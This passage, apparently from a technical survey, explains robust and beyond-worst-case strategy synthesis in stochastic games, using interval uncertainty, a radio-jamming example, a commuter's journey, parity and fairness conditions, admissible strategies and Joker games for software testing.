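This translation works for any interval when nature has only two options. With more options, every part-time adversary still corresponds to a set of intervals, but some sets of intervals don't correspond to any part-time adversary. For example, if a transmitter jams one of three channels, each with probability between 0.2 and 0.4, the minimum probabilities add up to 0.6. A part-time adversary would control the remaining 0.4 and could use all of it on one channel, raising that channel's probability to 0.6, above the maximum of 0.4.

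In reinforcement learning, action-robust MDPs include a part-time adversary. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the controller's with a small fixed probability. If an adversary picked the sender's channel one time in ten, while the transmitter followed a fair coin, the sender would get 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Here the adversary sometimes controls the sender, whereas in the interval model it controls the jammer.

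### What nature knows when it chooses

With the interval [0.4, 0.6], it makes no difference whether nature sees the channel before it sets the odds. With wider intervals it does.

| Share of attempts on which the jammer is hostile | Range for the chance that A is jammed | Value if nature commits before the sender's action is drawn | Value if nature answers each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
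| 20% | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 40% | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

If nature must choose the probabilities before the sender acts, the value stops falling once the range includes 0.7. From there on, the sender can use A with probability 0.4 and get 0.48 whatever nature chooses. If nature can choose them after seeing each action, mixing the channels doesn't help, and the value falls to 0.3.

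Modellers express this difference through rectangularity, the degree to which nature's choices at different points are independent. In an (s,a)-rectangular model, nature chooses separately for each state-action pair. It can jam A when the sender uses A and B when the sender uses B, which gives the last column of the table. In a model that is only s-rectangular, nature chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in that state may be linked. In the radio example, a single q then applies to both channels, which gives the third column.

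An s-rectangular model describes a broken transmitter better, since the transmitter's faults can't adapt to the channel the sender is using. The optimality equation above assumes the (s,a)-rectangular kind, which is easier to solve. For s-rectangular models, Zhong and Ye show that the best strategy can require irrational probabilities even when every number in the model is rational.

The probabilities in different states can also be linked. In an example from PRISM, the player has to get through two uncertain steps. The first succeeds with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is the same unknown number between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst-case probability of getting through both is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. An (s,a)-rectangular model lets nature choose p separately for each step, which lowers the worst case to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. An underwater vehicle in an unknown current can face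 this kind of link, because a current that helps it on the way out may hinder it on the way back.

The modeller also has to decide whether nature chooses only once or can choose again later. Suppose the transmitter is stuck on one channel, but nobody knows which, and the sender has two attempts. If the sender uses A and then B, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72 if the transmitter is stuck on A, and 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92 if it is stuck on B, so the probability is at least 0.72 in either case. If the transmitter could follow the sender from channel to channel, the sender's best strategy would be to use A twice, which would succeed with probability only 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

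Nature is easier to plan against when it must keep the same probabilities throughout, but only if its choices for different states and actions are linked. If nature can choose separately for each state and action, and there is no deadline, it can do as much harm by keeping the same probabilities on every visit as by changing them. With a deadline, its most harmful choice may depend on the time left.

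### Two players and an uncertain nature

The interval models so far have one decision-maker and nature. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) adds uncertain probabilities to games in which two players move at the same time. Earlier methods required every probability to be known exactly, handled only turn-based play or yes-or-no questions, or learned from samples without giving guarantees.

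A robust concurrent stochastic game has the same players, states and moves as an ordinary one, but for each state s and pair of moves (a, b) it has an uncertainty set U(s, a, b) of distributions instead of a single distribution. In the interval version, which He and Parker's software can solve, each transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability. The lower bound may be zero only if the upper bound is also zero, so nature can change how likely a possible transition is but can't remove it. For example, a sender who retries forever will succeed with probability 1 if each attempt has at least a one in a thousand chance of working. Without the rule, the lower bound could be zero, and the sender might never succeed.

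When the players are opponents, player 1's robust value is

V(s) = sup_σ inf_π inf_P E_s(σ, π, P),

where σ and π are the two players' strategies, P is nature's choice of distributions, and E_s is player 1's expected payoff from state s. The two infima stand next to each other because player 2 and nature both push the payoff down. Since they want the same thing, He and Parker merge them into one player. After the players have chosen the moves a and b in state s, the game goes to an extra state that records s, a and b. There player 1 waits while player 2, now acting for nature, picks a corner of the uncertainty set, and chance draws the next state.

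The result is an ordinary concurrent game, so the existing theory applies and the game has a value. If player 1 wants to reach a target with no deadline, player 1 can get as close to the value as it likes with a memoryless strategy, and player 2 has a memoryless best strategy. As in hide-or-run, player 1 may have no strategy that achieves the value exactly.

In practice, the software never builds the extra states. In each round of value iteration, it first finds nature's worst distribution for every pair of moves, using the procedure for intervals described above. It then solves the matrix game with the entries

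M_s(a, b) = min over P in U(s, a, b) of Σ_t P(t) · v(t).

He and Parker also prove that the value is the same whether nature chooses before or after the players. Their model is rectangular, so a nature that commits first still chooses a separate distribution for every pair of moves, and loses nothing by not seeing the moves. In the radio example, the order changed the value from 0.48 to 0.3 because committing first meant choosing one q for both channels.

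Suppose the sender and a hostile jammer again choose at the same time, and each delivery probability in the table is uncertain by 0.05 in either direction. Nature lowers every entry by 0.05.

| | Jammer jams A | Jammer jams B |
|---|---|---|
| Sender uses A | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Sender uses B | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Lowering all four entries by the same amount leaves the best strategies unchanged. The sender still uses A with probability 0.4, and the value falls from 0.48 to 0.43. If nature helped the sender instead, the value would be 0.53, so the true value is between 0.43 and 0.53. With retries at probability ½, the range is about 0.60 to 0.69.

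### Why nature sometimes needs its own seat

The modeller can't treat nature as part of player 2 if the players have different goals but aren't opponents, like two robots that each want to reach their own corner of a room. Player 2 then has no reason to harm player 1, and probabilities that are bad for one robot may be good for the other. The modeller has to decide which player nature's choice should be worst for.

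He and Parker make nature a third player that minimises the sum of the two players' payoffs. They look for strategies that form a Nash equilibrium under every distribution nature may choose, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Among these robust equilibria, they select the one with the highest guaranteed sum.

A robust equilibrium does not always exist. Suppose a player can choose between two moves, each of which reaches the player's goal with an unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Whether the player picks one move or mixes the two, another choice may be better, so no strategy is best under all the allowed probabilities.

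Solving the three-player game is also not enough to find the robust equilibria, because nature there chooses the probabilities that are worst for the two players together, and under other probabilities one of them might want to switch strategies. He and Parker therefore test each candidate separately. They compute the most each player could gain by switching under any probabilities nature can choose, and discard the candidate if either player's gain exceeds a small tolerance.

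Minimising the sum is a reasonable convention, but it gives less protection than the zero-sum version. The reported solution gives each player's payoff under the distributions that are worst for the sum, and a player's payoff could be lower under other distributions.

### How much robustness costs in practice

He and Parker built their method into the PRISM-games software and tested it on a laptop-class processor with 16 GB of memory. They took existing models of concurrent games and let every probability other than 0 and 1 vary by up to 0.01 in either direction for most models, and by up to 1/257 for the Aloha network protocol. The table gives some of the zero-sum results, with times for the main computation only.

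| Game and goal of player 1 | States | Value with exact odds | Robust value | Time with exact odds | Time with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crosses a 12 × 12 grid within 12 steps without a collision | 20,450 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 3.9 s | 7.2 s |
| Radio user sends successfully in at least half of 12 time slots | 1,623 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.25 s | 0.64 s |
| Investor maximises profit over 36 months | 1,398,441 | 4.85 | 4.70 | 722 s | 831 s |
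| Two Aloha users send their packets before a deadline | 2,237,981 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21 s | 37 s |

The radio game resembles the jamming problem that Santos analysed. Santos and Parker report that robust analysis took at most about twice as long as ordinary analysis in the zero-sum games. The radio game's main computation took somewhat more than twice as long, but still less than a second. In one Aloha model, the robust version was faster, at 71 minutes rather than 78, because it needed fewer rounds of value iteration. The slowest zero-sum game, a network with about 715,000 states, took 11 hours with or without intervals.

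Robust analysis took much longer when the players were not opponents. The total time rose from 9 seconds to 48 minutes for the two robots on the 12 × 12 grid, and from 4 seconds to 55 minutes for an Aloha game with 413,035 states. But the increase depends heavily on the game. In a model of users sharing a channel, the time rose only from 578 to 614 seconds. For one goal in the robot model, the software found no robust equilibrium.

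In one robot model, the analysis was fastest when the uncertainty was either very small or close to the largest amount allowed, so wider intervals don't always make the analysis slower. Giving nature more freedom makes each round slower but can reduce the number of rounds.

These tests show that the method can handle large models, but not how well it predicts real systems, because He and Parker chose the width of the intervals by hand instead of estimating it from data.

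### When caution goes too far

An uncertainty of 0.01 per transition lowered the robot's chance of success from 0.52 to 0.42. On a 4 × 4 grid with four steps, the same uncertainty lowered it only from 0.81 to 0.77. The effect grows with the number of steps because nature may choose the worst probabilities at each one. He and Parker also find that the effect is greater in larger and more connected models.

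If the errors in the estimates are unrelated to each other, some will make the journey harder and others will make it easier. They are unlikely to all be as harmful as possible. The lower bound of 0.42 is still valid, but the robot will probably do better, so a designer who relied on the bound alone might reject a good robot.

One remedy is to link probabilities that have a common cause, which raised the guarantee from 0.16 to 0.24 in PRISM's example. The modeller then has to know how they are linked, and the model becomes harder to solve. More general uncertainty sets often make the computation intractable even with a single decision-maker, which is partly why He and Parker chose separate intervals.

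Collecting more data also makes the result less cautious. After about 100 observations of a transmitter that jams each channel equally often, a 95% confidence interval for the probability of jamming A is roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and the sender can count on 0.54. After 10,000 observations, the interval is about 0.49 to 0.51, and the sender can count on 0.594. However, this guarantee holds only if the true probability lies in the interval. If a model has 20 independently estimated 95% intervals, the chance that all of them are correct is about 36%. To be 95% confident in the whole model, the engineer needs wider intervals, which make the result more cautious again.

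Caution about the odds may also leave the sender no worse off. With the interval [0.4, 0.6], the cautious sender uses A, as it would if it knew the odds were even. The robust analysis changes the guaranteed value but not the sender's choice, so the sender still gets 0.6 if the odds are even. The choice changes only when the interval extends beyond 0.7, and a designer can look for such thresholds before collecting more data.

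The designer can also compute the best case over the same intervals. If the odds lie in [0.4, 0.6], channel A delivers with a probability between 0.54 and 0.66. The lower figure matters for a safety requirement, but the whole range is more informative for estimating everyday performance.

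## Guarantees against the worst case combined with good odds

Even when an uncertainty set protects an average against wrong odds, a single attempt can fail through bad luck. A sender guaranteed a delivery probability of 0.54 can still lose almost half of its messages. Some requirements, such as arriving before a meeting starts, must hold every time, while others, such as a short journey, only need to hold on average. A designer can combine the two by treating the same environment as hostile for the first kind of requirement and as random for the second.

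### A journey to work

The commuter who buys a train pass on the basis of average times, but wants certainty on the morning of a meeting, comes from a worked example by Randour. The diagram in a talk on the same example, Randour's *Planning a Journey in an Uncertain Environment* (2016), gives the commuter three ways to travel:

- The car takes 1 minute to reach the road. The drive then takes 20 minutes in light traffic (probability 0.2), 30 in medium traffic (0.7) or 70 in heavy traffic (0.1).
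- The station is 2 minutes away. With probability 0.9 a train is ready, and it takes 35 minutes. Otherwise the commuter can wait 3 minutes, after which a train comes with probability 0.9, or go home again in 2 minutes. A commuter who has waited in vain faces the same choice again.
- The bicycle always takes 45 minutes.

The car has the lowest average time, at 1 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.7 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 33 minutes, but one drive in ten takes 71 minutes.

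Suppose the commuter wants to arrive within 40 minutes at least 95% of the time. Driving meets that limit only 90% of the time. Randour's solution is to take the train and wait as long as necessary. The journey takes 37 minutes if a train is ready and exactly 40 if the commuter has to wait once, so the commuter is on time with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

An even better plan in the diagram is to wait only once. If there is still no train, the commuter can be home 7 minutes after first setting out and take the car, reaching work after 28 or 38 minutes in all unless traffic is heavy. This raises the probability to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999. The plan needs memory because the commuter at home chooses the train the first time and the car the second.

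On the morning of the meeting, the commuter must be certain to arrive within 60 minutes. Randour therefore ignores the probabilities and lets an adversary decide the traffic and the trains. The adversary would choose heavy traffic for the car and would never send a train. The bicycle is guaranteed to arrive in time, but its average of 45 minutes is 12 minutes longer than the car's.

The commuter can do better by trying the train first and keeping the bicycle in reserve. To cycle to work by minute 60, the commuter has to be home by minute 15. After n waits at the station, the commuter can be home at minute 2 + 3n + 2. Three waits lead home at minute 13, and a fourth would lead home at minute 16, which is too late. The commuter should therefore wait up to three times and then go home for the bicycle, which takes 58 minutes altogether. The average time is

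0.9 × 37 + 0.09 × 40 + 0.009 × 43 + 0.0009 × 46 + 0.0001 × 58 ≈ 37.334.

Randour gives 58 minutes for the worst case and about 37.34 for the average. The average matches a slightly different plan, in which the commuter leaves after two waits, counting the missing train on arrival as the first of three delays. That plan averages 37.342 minutes and has a worst case of 55.

| Plan | Average time (minutes) | Worst case (minutes) | Probability of arriving within 40 minutes |
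|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 33 | 71 | 0.9 |
| Train, with unlimited waiting | 37.33 | No limit | 0.99 |
| Train, one wait, then car | 37.30 | 78 | 0.999 |
| Bicycle | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Train, three waits, then bicycle | 37.33 | 58 | 0.99 |

The guarantee adds about a twentieth of a second to the average journey compared with waiting indefinitely for a train, because the commuter needs the reserve bicycle only once in 10,000 trips. But it adds more than four minutes compared with taking the car.

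The last plan also needs memory. The commuter has to count the waits and choose differently at home after coming back from the station. A commuter without memory could guarantee the 60 minutes only by always cycling. Tossing a coin at home wouldn't help, since the coin might land on the station side every time.

### Beyond the worst case

Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, call the general problem beyond-worst-case synthesis. The designer starts with a 2-player game, a description of how player 2 usually behaves, in the form of probabilities for its moves, and two thresholds μ and ν. If f is the payoff of a play, the task is to find a finite-memory strategy for player 1 such that

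- f > μ on every play, whatever player 2 does;
- the average of f is above ν if player 2 behaves as usual.

For a quantity to be minimized, such as travel time, the inequalities are reversed. The second condition adds a requirement only if ν is greater than μ, because a payoff that exceeds μ on every play also exceeds μ on average.

Player 2 is a full player in the first condition and a half player in the second. If the probabilities are wrong, the average may be worse than expected, but the guarantee still holds. Bruyère and colleagues also allow some of player 2's moves to have probability zero in its usual behaviour. The guarantee covers those moves too, so it protects player 1 against possible behaviour that nobody has observed, but not against moves that the modeller left out of the graph.

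For travel times and similar quantities, the designer can solve the problem in two steps, as in the commuter example. First, the designer adds a clock to the state, so that "in the waiting room at minute 8" and "in the waiting room at minute 11" become different states, and removes every action after which a hostile environment could force player 1 to miss the deadline. Waiting is allowed at minute 8 but not at minute 11. Every strategy that uses only the remaining actions is safe, so the designer then finds the one with the lowest average time by solving an ordinary MDP.

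Tracking elapsed time makes the model larger. A deadline of 60 minutes needs up to 61 copies of each state, and measuring it in seconds needs up to 3,601. Bruyère and colleagues prove that the combined problem is NP-hard, which makes a much faster general method unlikely, although each half of the problem is easy on its own. They also show that the strategy may need memory proportional to the worst-case threshold μ. In their example, player 1 can make an attempt that adds 2 to the total and succeeds half the time, or finish immediately by adding about μ/2. The best safe plan is to make about μ/4 attempts and then take the sure option, so a larger μ requires a longer count.

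### Guarantees on a long-run average

Tracking elapsed time doesn't help when the payoff is the long-run average of an infinite play. Early losses don't affect this average, so player 1 can take risks for as long as it likes if it makes up for any losses later. No finite list of safe actions can therefore describe all the safe strategies.

*Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente et al., 2015) shows an alternative in a game with three states. In state 1, player 1 can stay and earn 1, or move to state 2 and earn nothing. From state 2, player 1 can go back to state 1 or on to state 3, again earning nothing. In state 3, the environment moves. With probability 0.9, player 1 goes to state 1 and earns 6, and otherwise goes back to state 2 and earns nothing.

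Staying in state 1 earns exactly 1 per step. Going to state 3 whenever possible earns 5.4 on average for every 2.9 steps, or about 1.86 per step, but a hostile environment could reduce this to 0 by never giving a reward. If player 1 needs more than 1/3 per step in every case and more than 1.5 on average, the first strategy fails the average requirement and the second fails the worst-case requirement.

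Brenguier and colleagues combine the profitable and safe strategies. Player 1 follows the profitable strategy for K steps and then checks its earnings. If it has earned more than 1/3 per step, it follows the same strategy for another K steps. Otherwise, it follows the safe strategy for L steps before returning to the profitable one.

Setting L equal to K is enough for the guarantee if K is above 6. At worst, player 1 earns nothing for K steps and takes two more to return to state 1, so it earns at least K − 2 in 2K steps, which is more than a third per step. If K is large, a normal environment almost never pushes the earnings below the limit, so player 1 rarely has to play safe and its average approaches 1.86.

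For long-run averages, Bruyère and colleagues find that the combined problem is in the same complexity class as the worst-case problem alone. However, a strategy with infinite memory can sometimes achieve more than any strategy with finite memory, which is not true for travel times.

### Hostile days with random traffic

A model can also let an adversary choose the kind of day and leave what happens during it to chance. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) describes a commuter who may face a train strike, a highway accident, both or neither. Each of these four kinds of day has its own probabilities, and the commuter doesn't know in advance which kind it is. The commuter wants to be 95% sure of arriving within 40 minutes on days without a strike, 50 minutes when there is only a strike, and 75 minutes when there is both a strike and an accident.

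A single plan meets all these requirements. The commuter goes to the station and waits at most twice. If still there after the second wait, the commuter returns home and takes the car, leaving the highway for a slower road after failing twice to make progress. On a day with a strike but no accident, a commuter who follows this plan arrives in time with probability about 0.97.

The modeller could instead combine the four kinds of day into one MDP, weighting each by how common it is. But if strikes were rare, a plan could do very badly on strike days and still have a good average.

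### One condition surely, another almost surely

Parity objectives allow a similar combination without costs or payoffs. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, 2026) studies turn-based 2½-player games in which player 1 has to meet one parity condition on every possible play and a second with probability 1. The first condition must therefore hold even if player 2 chose the outcomes of the random moves, whereas the second takes their probabilities into account.

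A delivery problem shows why it is difficult to combine a worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one. A sender repeatedly tries to deliver messages, each time using either a free link that works half the time or an expensive courier who always succeeds. Messages must keep arriving forever on every possible play, and with probability 1 the sender must use the courier only a finite number of times. A sender that never uses the courier breaks the first condition, because the link fails forever on some plays, while one that always uses the courier breaks the second.

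The solution is for the sender to try the link more times with each new message, making n attempts for the n-th message before calling the courier. It then needs the courier for that message with probability 1/2ⁿ. After ten messages, the chance that it will ever call the courier again is below 0.001, and this chance keeps shrinking towards zero. Yet messages keep being delivered even if the link never works again.

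A sender with finite memory cannot both guarantee delivery and almost surely call the courier only finitely often. If the link keeps failing, the sender eventually returns to an earlier memory state and repeats its actions, so to be sure of delivering, it must call the courier after at most some fixed number of failures. Runs of failures of that length almost surely keep occurring, so the sender would call the courier infinitely often. In practice this matters little, since a sender that stops counting at 30 would use the courier for about one message in a billion.

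Before Doyen and Guha's work, researchers knew that player 1 may need infinite memory in these games even without an opponent (the delivery problem has the same structure as their example), while player 2 never needs any. They had also established how hard the problem is in general. But the known algorithm went through all of player 2's memoryless strategies, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the game, and it didn't produce a winning strategy for player 1. Researchers had described winning strategies only for MDPs.

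Doyen and Guha's strategy generalises the sender's growing patience. Player 1 begins with a strategy that meets both conditions almost surely. Whenever it sees the same odd priority of the first condition N times without seeing a higher one, it ignores the second condition until it has repaired the first, then returns to its original strategy. It keeps raising N so that the chance of needing a repair in round i is below 1/2ⁱ. With probability 1, player 1 eventually stops needing repairs.

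To find the states from which player 1 can win, their algorithm uses the highest priority, d, of the condition that must hold surely.

- If d is even, seeing it is good for player 1. The algorithm discards the states from which player 1 can't meet both conditions almost surely. It then sets aside the states from which player 1 can force a visit to d even against hostile chance, and solves the game on the rest, counting any chance move out of the rest as a win. If player 1 wins everywhere there, it wins from every state that the algorithm hasn't discarded. Otherwise, the algorithm also discards the losing states and those from which player 2 can reach them with positive probability, and solves what remains.
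- If d is odd, seeing it is bad for player 1. The algorithm sets aside the states from which player 2 can reach d with positive probability, and solves the game on the rest. If player 1 wins nowhere there, it wins nowhere at all. Otherwise, it wins from the winning states and from all states that let it force its way to them, and the algorithm solves what remains.

Each new problem has fewer priorities or fewer states than the one before, so the process ends. It still takes exponential time in the worst case, whereas the older method always did.

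The memory that player 1 needs depends on the two conditions.

| Condition that must hold surely | Almost surely, some event recurs forever | Almost surely, some event eventually stops | Any parity condition, almost surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some event recurs forever | Finite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Some event eventually stops | None | None | None |
| Any parity condition | Finite | Infinite | Infinite |

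The delivery problem belongs in the middle of the first row. A designer who can phrase the strict requirement as "this eventually stops happening" can avoid memory. Doyen and Guha mention that one natural extension, requiring the second condition with some probability below 1, remains open for two-player games. Researchers have solved it for MDPs.

### Fairness as chance without numbers

Doyen and Guha's answers depend only on which chance moves are possible, so the modeller doesn't have to know how likely they are. Fairness takes this further by removing the probabilities from the model. *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness* (Banerjee, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) marks some of the environment's moves as live. If a play visits a state infinitely often, the environment must make each live move from that state infinitely often. For example, a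 robot may assume that other robots will always clear a narrow passage eventually, because they have places to go on the other side.

The modeller replaces the half player by giving its states to player 2 and marking every move from them as live. Banerjee and colleagues prove that player 1 then wins from exactly the states where it could win almost surely in the original 2½-player game. This holds for parity objectives and the larger class of Rabin objectives.

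One direction of the proof is simple. In a finite game with fixed probabilities, a random play is fair with probability 1. A strategy that wins every fair play therefore wins almost surely.

For the other direction, suppose that player 1 has a memoryless strategy that wins almost surely but loses some fair play. Because the play is fair, no chance move leads out of the set of states it visits infinitely often. When chance moves are random, player 2 could therefore reach this set with positive probability, stay there and keep visiting all of its states. The same priorities would recur as in the losing play, so player 1 would lose with positive probability, which contradicts the assumption.

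With this result, a modeller who assumes that a link works now and then, but doesn't know how often, can still prove that a protocol will deliver messages. The result also means that an algorithm for fair games can solve games with chance. In two case studies, Banerjee and colleagues' software was about ten times as fast as a leading solver for stochastic games.

But fairness is a weaker assumption than randomness. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a fair environment with two live moves may alternate between them forever, whereas a repeatedly tossed coin will almost surely land on the same side twice in a row eventually. Their theorem still holds, because the states in that graph don't record whether a move was repeated. If the modeller adds the previous move to the state, fairness applies to each new state separately, and the environment can no longer alternate forever.

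Fairness also can't replace probabilities for estimating how long something takes, because a fair link may still lose the first million messages. A fair railway will eventually send the commuter a train, but that isn't enough to calculate the average of 37.33 minutes or the 99% chance of arriving within 40.

Fairness also cannot capture guarantees between 0 and 1. It restricts only what happens infinitely often, so it has no effect on a state that the play visits once. In the radio example with a single attempt, a merely fair environment could lose the message on either channel, and the sender's guarantee would fall from 0.3 to 0. If each retry is allowed with probability ½, the guarantee would fall from 0.46 to 0, because the environment could refuse the first retry. The two models agree only if the sender can always try again, in which case the message gets through in both.

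The modeller can also keep the half player's probabilities and require only player 2 to be fair, as in *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (2021), where player 2's strategy must produce a fair play with probability 1. This helps with totals such as time or fuel, which can grow without limit if player 2 can keep the play going forever. For example, a person standing in a robot's way could delay it indefinitely, but a fair person eventually steps aside. Some games end with probability 1 only because player 2 is fair, and an algorithm can recognise them from the graph.

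## Opponents with aims or limits of their own

A person who steps out of a robot's way probably wants to get somewhere too. A fairness assumption ensures that the person eventually moves in the model, but doesn't include the reason. A modeller who knows what the other party wants, what it can see or what mistakes it tends to make can build that into the model instead of treating the party as hostile, helpful or random.

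### A second player with its own goal

A player with a goal has no reason to ruin its own chances of reaching it. Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) base a rule for designing controllers on this observation in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*. One strategy dominates another if it wins against every opposing strategy that the other wins against, and against at least one more. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Under the rule, player 1 needs an admissible strategy that wins against every admissible strategy of player 2 but may lose against the others.

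A three-state game shows the difference this makes. Player 1 moves in state 1 and can stay there or go to state 2 or state 3. Player 2 moves in state 2 and can go to state 1 or state 3. Neither player can leave state 3. Player 1 wants to visit state 2 infinitely often, and player 2 wants to visit state 1 infinitely often.

A hostile player 2 would go to state 3 at the first opportunity, so player 1 has no strategy that wins against every opponent. But going to state 3 would make player 2 lose too. Player 2's only admissible strategy is to go back to state 1 every time, so player 1 wins against it by always going to state 2.

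If a half player controlled state 2 and chose between the two exits by a fair coin, the play would almost surely end in state 3. This would happen even if it chose state 3 only once in a thousand visits, because player 1 has to keep returning to state 2. Player 1 is safe here only if the opponent has a reason never to choose state 3.

An older rule only requires player 1 to win on plays where player 2 meets its own objective. In this game, player 1 could itself go to state 3 and satisfy the rule because player 2 would then fail, even though player 1 would fail as well. Brenguier and colleagues point out this weakness with a similar game in their survey. Admissibility removes it, because going to state 3 is a dominated choice for player 1 too.

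Brenguier and colleagues also apply their rule to a scheduler in an operating system. The scheduler takes turns with a device driver, which can request task 1, task 2 or both. The scheduler can run one task per turn. After a request, it must run task 1 on one of its next two turns and task 2 on exactly the second. A hostile driver could request both tasks every time, so that task 2 would soon be due on every scheduler turn, leaving none for task 1.

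But the driver's own objective is to keep requesting both tasks without repeating a request that the scheduler hasn't yet granted. A driver that plays admissibly therefore never makes task 2 due at two turns in a row. The scheduler can run task 2 when it is due and run task 1 in whichever of its two turns is free.

Rules based on equilibria also have solutions here, but some are odd. In one, the driver and the scheduler follow an agreed sequence of requests and grants, and each sabotages the other after any deviation. Brenguier and colleagues consider this senseless for a driver and an operating system. Under their own rule, each side can pick any strategy that satisfies the rule without agreeing on a sequence, and every combination of such strategies meets both objectives.

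The designer has to know the opponent's objective and assume that the opponent avoids dominated strategies. A driver with a bug might repeat its requests too early, and the scheduler would then miss deadlines. The method cannot estimate how often this would happen, because these games contain no probabilities.

### Admissible play when both sides choose at once

*Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to players who move simultaneously and may randomise their choices. Whether a strategy is dominated then depends on how certain the win has to be.

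The last stage of their example works like the game with the snowball and the two windows, except that player 1 wins once the two players' choices match. Tossing a fair coin each time dominates always picking the same option if player 1 only has to win with probability 1, but the ranking is reversed if player 1 has to win on every possible play. With the coin, an endless run of mismatches is possible against any opponent, so player 1 never wins surely, whereas a fixed choice wins surely against an opponent who always makes the matching choice.

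Basset and colleagues prove that every player has an admissible strategy under both standards, and they show how to recognise one. In turn-based games, a strategy is admissible if and only if it wins from every point where the player can win alone and never gives up a chance to win with others' help. In concurrent games, each move must also pass its own test. For example, suppose that play advances only if both players step forward at once. A player who waits for one round can still win later, but misses the chance to win with an opponent who would have stepped forward only in the first round.

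To find a strategy that wins against all admissible opponents, Basset and colleagues build a zero-sum game in which the players can make only undominated moves. The game has imperfect information because players can't always tell from the states they see which moves the others made.

### Counting favours

Sometimes the modeller knows that the other party isn't trying to cause harm but doesn't know its goal. *With a Little Help from Your Friends* (van den Bos and Stoelinga, 2023) introduces Joker games, in which player 1 can ask for help but tries to need as little as possible. Both players move at the same time, and a pair of moves may have several possible results, to which the model assigns no probabilities. Player 1 asks for help by playing a Joker, which lets it choose both players' moves and the result.

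A Joker costs 1 and an ordinary move costs nothing. The cost of a state, v(q), is the number of Jokers player 1 needs in the worst case to reach its goal from there. It is 0 in a goal state, and elsewhere

v(q) = min{ min_a max_{x, q′} v(q′), 1 + min_{q′} v(q′) }.

The first term is the cost of an ordinary move a when player 2's answer x and the resulting state q′ are the worst possible for player 1. The second is the cost of playing a Joker, which lets player 1 move to the best state one step away. The computation starts with every non-goal state at infinity and applies the equation repeatedly until no value changes.

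The same numbers can be computed by grouping the states into layers. The first layer contains the states from which player 1 can force a win without a Joker. Any other state needs one Joker if some possible step leads from it into the first layer, or if player 1 can force the play from it to a state with such a step. The states that need two or more Jokers are found in the same way, one layer at a time.

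Van den Bos and Stoelinga prove several properties of these games:

- Player 1 can win the Joker game from exactly those states from which some path leads to the goal. With unlimited Jokers, the game is therefore the same as under the cooperative reading.
- A strategy built from the layers uses the same number of Jokers on every play. Other strategies with the same worst-case cost may use fewer if player 2 happens to cooperate unasked.
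- Player 1 never needs to randomise when playing a Joker, but tossing coins elsewhere can save Jokers. In a matching game like the one above, player 1 needs one Joker without coins and none with them.
- A strategy that needs the fewest Jokers from every state is admissible if the other side has no memory, but may not be if it has. Some admissible strategies need more Jokers than necessary.

Nobody can actually play a Joker, so player 1 plays its own part of the Joker move and hopes that the opponent plays the other part. The part-time adversary was hostile on randomly chosen attempts, whereas a Joker strategy needs the opponent's help at particular points.

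Modelling the other party as a half player gives a different answer from a Joker game, even in a tiny example. In this example, the other party can either let player 1 through to the goal or keep it waiting in the same state. In an MDP, player 1 almost surely reaches the goal if there is any positive probability of being let through. In the Joker game, player 1 needs a Joker, because the other party might otherwise never let it through.

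A modeller who counts Jokers needs to know which favours are possible but not how likely they are, so choosing the plan with the fewest Jokers can mean choosing a poor one. A plan that relies on one favour with a probability of 0.1 needs fewer Jokers than a plan that relies on two independent favours with a probability of 0.9 each, but it succeeds only 10% of the time, compared with 81% for the second. If the other party never does a favour that a strategy relies on, the player may wait forever.

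### Jokers in software testing

Van den Bos and Stoelinga use Joker strategies to test software. A tester wants to bring a program into a particular state to look for faults there. The program determines some of its own outputs, so the tester can't always force it into that state, but the program isn't designed to avoid that state either.

They took models of four systems: the opening and closing of a TCP connection (26 states), an algorithm for electing a leader in a network (105), a drinks vending machine (269) and the file-storage service Dropbox (752). They picked five target states at random for TCP and 15 for each of the others. For each target, they ran a test based on a Joker strategy 10,000 times and compared it with 10,000 tests that chose actions at random.

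The Joker tests reached every target more often than the random tests, and in fewer steps on average. Most of the random tests rarely succeeded. They never reached five of the vending machine's states, each of which the Joker tests reached more than 3,500 times out of 10,000.

However, the experiment ran on simulated systems that chose outputs and resolved conflicts uniformly at random, so the simulated program was a half player with known odds. An MDP solver could have computed the test most likely to reach each target. The comparison shows that Joker tests are much better than aimless ones, but not how close they come to the best possible test. An MDP solver needs the odds, which testers of real programs seldom know, while Joker tests can be designed without them.

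### A hostile party that sees too little

An opponent can be entirely hostile and still lack information. In the radio example, the sender can guarantee 0.48 if the jammer can't tell which channel is in use, but only 0.30 if it can. The jammer might instead have a detector that identifies the channel with probability r, and have to guess when the detector fails. The sender never learns whether the detector worked.

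The half player is useful here as well, since it determines whether the detector works, which happens with probability r. A sender who uses A with probability 0.4 gets 0.24 when the detector works and 0.48 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.48 − 0.24r. This is the best the sender can do when r is at most 0.75. Above that, the sender does best to always use A, which guarantees 0.30. A detector that works three times in four therefore lowers the sender's payoff as much as a perfect one.

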